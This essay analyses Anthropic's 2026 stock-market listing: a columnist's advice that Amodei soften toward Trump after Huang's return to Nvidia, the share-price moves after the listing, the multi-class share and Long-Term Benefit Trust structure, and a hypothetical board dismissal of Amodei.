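On open-weight models, each man's opinion suits his business. If many companies can build on free models, Nvidia has more customers for its chips, while Anthropic needs buyers to believe that Claude is worth a much higher price. Their opinions on exports also suit their businesses, since allowing more chip exports would give Nvidia a larger market and Anthropic better-equipped competitors. This doesn't make either man insincere, but it affects what Anthropic could sensibly give up.

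Reece quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who believes the export dispute was the true cause of Huang's downfall. When the first American controls limited how fast exported chips could exchange data, Nvidia quickly released the A800 for China, an existing chip with a third of its connections disabled. Thompson thinks Nvidia did the minimum the law required and ignored its purpose. If Amodei moved towards Huang's position on exports, he would be joining a fight in which Nvidia has lost a good deal of Congress's trust.

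"Softening" could mean a change of manner or a change of policy, and Olson doesn't distinguish between them. Amodei could be politer to Trump, or talk less about catastrophe, without publishing Claude's parameters or supporting chip sales. OpenAI also keeps its leading models closed, yet Altman got on with Trump well enough to announce a huge data-centre project beside him at the White House in January 2025. A change of policy would cost Anthropic much more. Its shareholders would be unlikely to welcome Amodei helping competitors that give their models away, or helping Chinese competitors get chips, so his duty to shareholders is a reason to keep both policies.

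Anthropic had begun to change its tone before anyone could learn from Huang. It published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October, three days before the first press reports about Huang. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly, plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and tries to sound like a normal business. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly finds "wiggle room" in the filing. The board already included Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. If Anthropic's language becomes milder in 2027, the stock-market listing will explain it at least as well as Huang's return.

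Anthropic does not seem to have answered Olson's column in public.

### The listing and the share price

Olson offers one piece of market evidence. On 23 November Anthropic's shares fell while other technology shares rallied on the news about Huang.

The listing itself had gone well. According to Patience, Anthropic first offered investors 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it settled on 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), so demand had been stronger than the banks expected. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the total to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced the additional purchase when the sale closed on 20 November.

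Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, dropped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

By the morning of 25 November the shares had fallen to $78, a fifth below the first day's close and 6 per cent below the offer price. *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic* (2026), from the market-news site 24/7 Wall St., blames cheap open-weight models of the kind Huang champions, and concludes that good relations with Washington are now part of a company's competitive advantage.

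Three days' trading is too little to support that conclusion. On one of those days, Friday 20 November, technology shares fell heavily and Nvidia lost 14 per cent. Huang was still out of his job then, so his return cannot explain that day's losses. Olson also suggests that investors on the Monday may instead have been choosing between companies that supply AI infrastructure and companies that sell AI services. Somebody who had bought Anthropic on Thursday might sell it on Monday to buy Nvidia without any view about the White House.

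New shares are also volatile. At the top of the original price range Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the public offering was only about 6 per cent of the company. A fairly small group of buyers and sellers therefore set the price for all of it. On the evening of 25 November the shares were back at $82.79, up 6 per cent since the morning, after the computer maker Dell reported a record backlog of AI orders. Lost contracts or new limits on sales would be better evidence that Huang's return has damaged Anthropic, but those would take months to appear.

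### Who controls Anthropic

Olson's third premise, that Anthropic has a duty to its shareholders, is true, but the duty is weaker than Nvidia's and Anthropic's shareholders have less power to enforce it. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each class.

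| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
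| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust is designed to have five trustees, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders decide the other three seats because their single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders combined. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, states that Class A shareholders are likely to have little influence.

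The founders needed the extra votes because they own little of the company. Amodei reportedly holds only about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He also does not personally control the founders' share. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, that share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

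Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says this gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of decisions such as releasing a model. The company added the trust because it did not think latitude was enough. Delaware law protects directors who strike this balance in good faith, much as the business judgment rule protects Nvidia's. Anthropic's directors could therefore lawfully decide that staying on bad terms with the president was worth some lost profit.

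The share price matters more to Anthropic's leaders than investors' voting power suggests, because the company will need a great deal of money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion in hand before the listing and raised about $92 billion, before fees, from the shares it sold itself. Future revenue will pay for part of the rest, but if Anthropic has to sell more shares, a low price will make that expensive. Amodei is under pressure to please investors because of these bills, and hardly at all because investors could replace him.

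It is less clear who can change the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that large enough majorities of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, the company had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes rules under which the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the board quickly.

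Critics doubt that these powers would work under pressure. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wants investors to ask whether the authority to pause a model's release would survive a missed revenue target. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore care about the mission or find it hard to oppose the founders.

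### If the board dismissed Amodei

The following scenario is hypothetical, and there is no sign that Anthropic's directors want Amodei to leave. Suppose they conclude that he misled them about a new model's safety tests, much as OpenAI's former directors say Altman misled them.

The trust's directors could dismiss Amodei by themselves if they filled all four of their seats on the seven-member board and all agreed. According to loops, however, one of those seats was vacant in early October. Liddell, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, held the other three. The remaining directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, the vote would have been tied at three, and under the charter in force before the listing the chief executive broke ties. Amodei would have faced strong demands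 to leave the room while the others voted on his job, and if he had left, the trust's directors would have won three to two. The trust can avoid this problem by keeping its seats full.

The aftermath of a vote to dismiss Amodei would be more awkward than at OpenAI or Nvidia, because he would probably keep his board seat. Altman and Huang lost theirs along with their jobs. The trust does not elect Amodei's seat, and directors normally cannot remove one another under Delaware law, so whether he kept it would depend on the founders' votes. His sister chairs the board, is president of the company and sits on the committee that nominates directors. The trust's directors would probably need a separate committee to run the search for a successor, so that Amodei would not help choose his own replacement.

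The founders could not undo the decision alone. Their 50.1 per cent gives them no say over the trust's directors, and they might not agree among themselves. But if Mowshowitz reads the rules correctly, they could try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, though they would have to stay at the company to do it. Founders who resigned in protest would bring the trust closer to full control, so a walkout might weaken Amodei's side legally, even though it strengthened Altman's in 2023.

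The staff would be the most dangerous opponents, as they were at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees also have some voting rights through their Class E shares, whereas OpenAI's had none. Several large competitors would be glad to hire them, including Google, which is also among Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers.

Anthropic employees' loyalty might be divided, however. Amodei and the other founders left OpenAI and set up a company centred on safety, which is presumably why many of the staff joined. Some employees would side with the board if it published the test results and what Amodei had told the directors about them. If it published only a vague sentence about candour, as OpenAI's board did, it would probably face a similar letter from staff within days.

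Shareholders would sell, and a 23 per cent fall like Nvidia's would cost them about $345 billion if Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion. They could not vote out the directors responsible, and the directors could answer that they had weighed the loss against the public purpose. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing, so the board would not need new money for many months. That is the biggest practical difference from OpenAI in 2023, which relied on Microsoft for both money and computers.

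Suppliers have more at stake than investors who can sell their shares. Nscale, a data-centre company, has placed an order for Nvidia chips that it cannot cancel, to fulfil a $45 billion contract with Anthropic in West Virginia, and according to Patience it has no binding financing yet for the site. Lenders might refuse to commit while nobody knew who would run Anthropic in six months. Nscale would then have good reason to ask the board to settle the leadership quickly, and bringing Amodei back would be the quickest way.

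The government would probably oppose Amodei's return. Trump helped Huang because he liked him and wanted the market to recover. He would also worry about the market if Anthropic's shares collapsed, but he has insulted Amodei and might be delighted to see him go. The directors would then have to prove that they had not dismissed Amodei to please the president. They might also be pressed to appoint someone more obliging in return for export permissions or Pentagon contracts.

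The remaining route is through the trustees, who can remove the trust's directors and so could reverse the dismissal by replacing those who voted for it. With five trustees, this might take only three votes, and founders, staff and suppliers would all know to lobby them. The trustees have no shares to lose, which should help them hold out against investors. But OpenAI's directors had no shares at stake either, and the trustees could still fear destroying the company whose mission they are supposed to guard.

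Anthropic's board could probably withstand its shareholders, which Nvidia's could not do for long. But Anthropic's board would probably give way if the founders and most of the staff acted together. Its best chance of resisting them would be to appoint another co-founder as chief executive immediately. Six others were still on the founders' list in October, so Anthropic need not depend on Amodei as Nvidia does on Huang, if one of the six is willing to replace him.

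Following Olson's advice would also affect Anthropic's governance in a way she does not discuss. If Amodei won Trump's friendship, Anthropic might regain foreign customers and government work. But Amodei would also gain a powerful ally in any later dispute with his directors, who would find it harder to dismiss him and keep him out.
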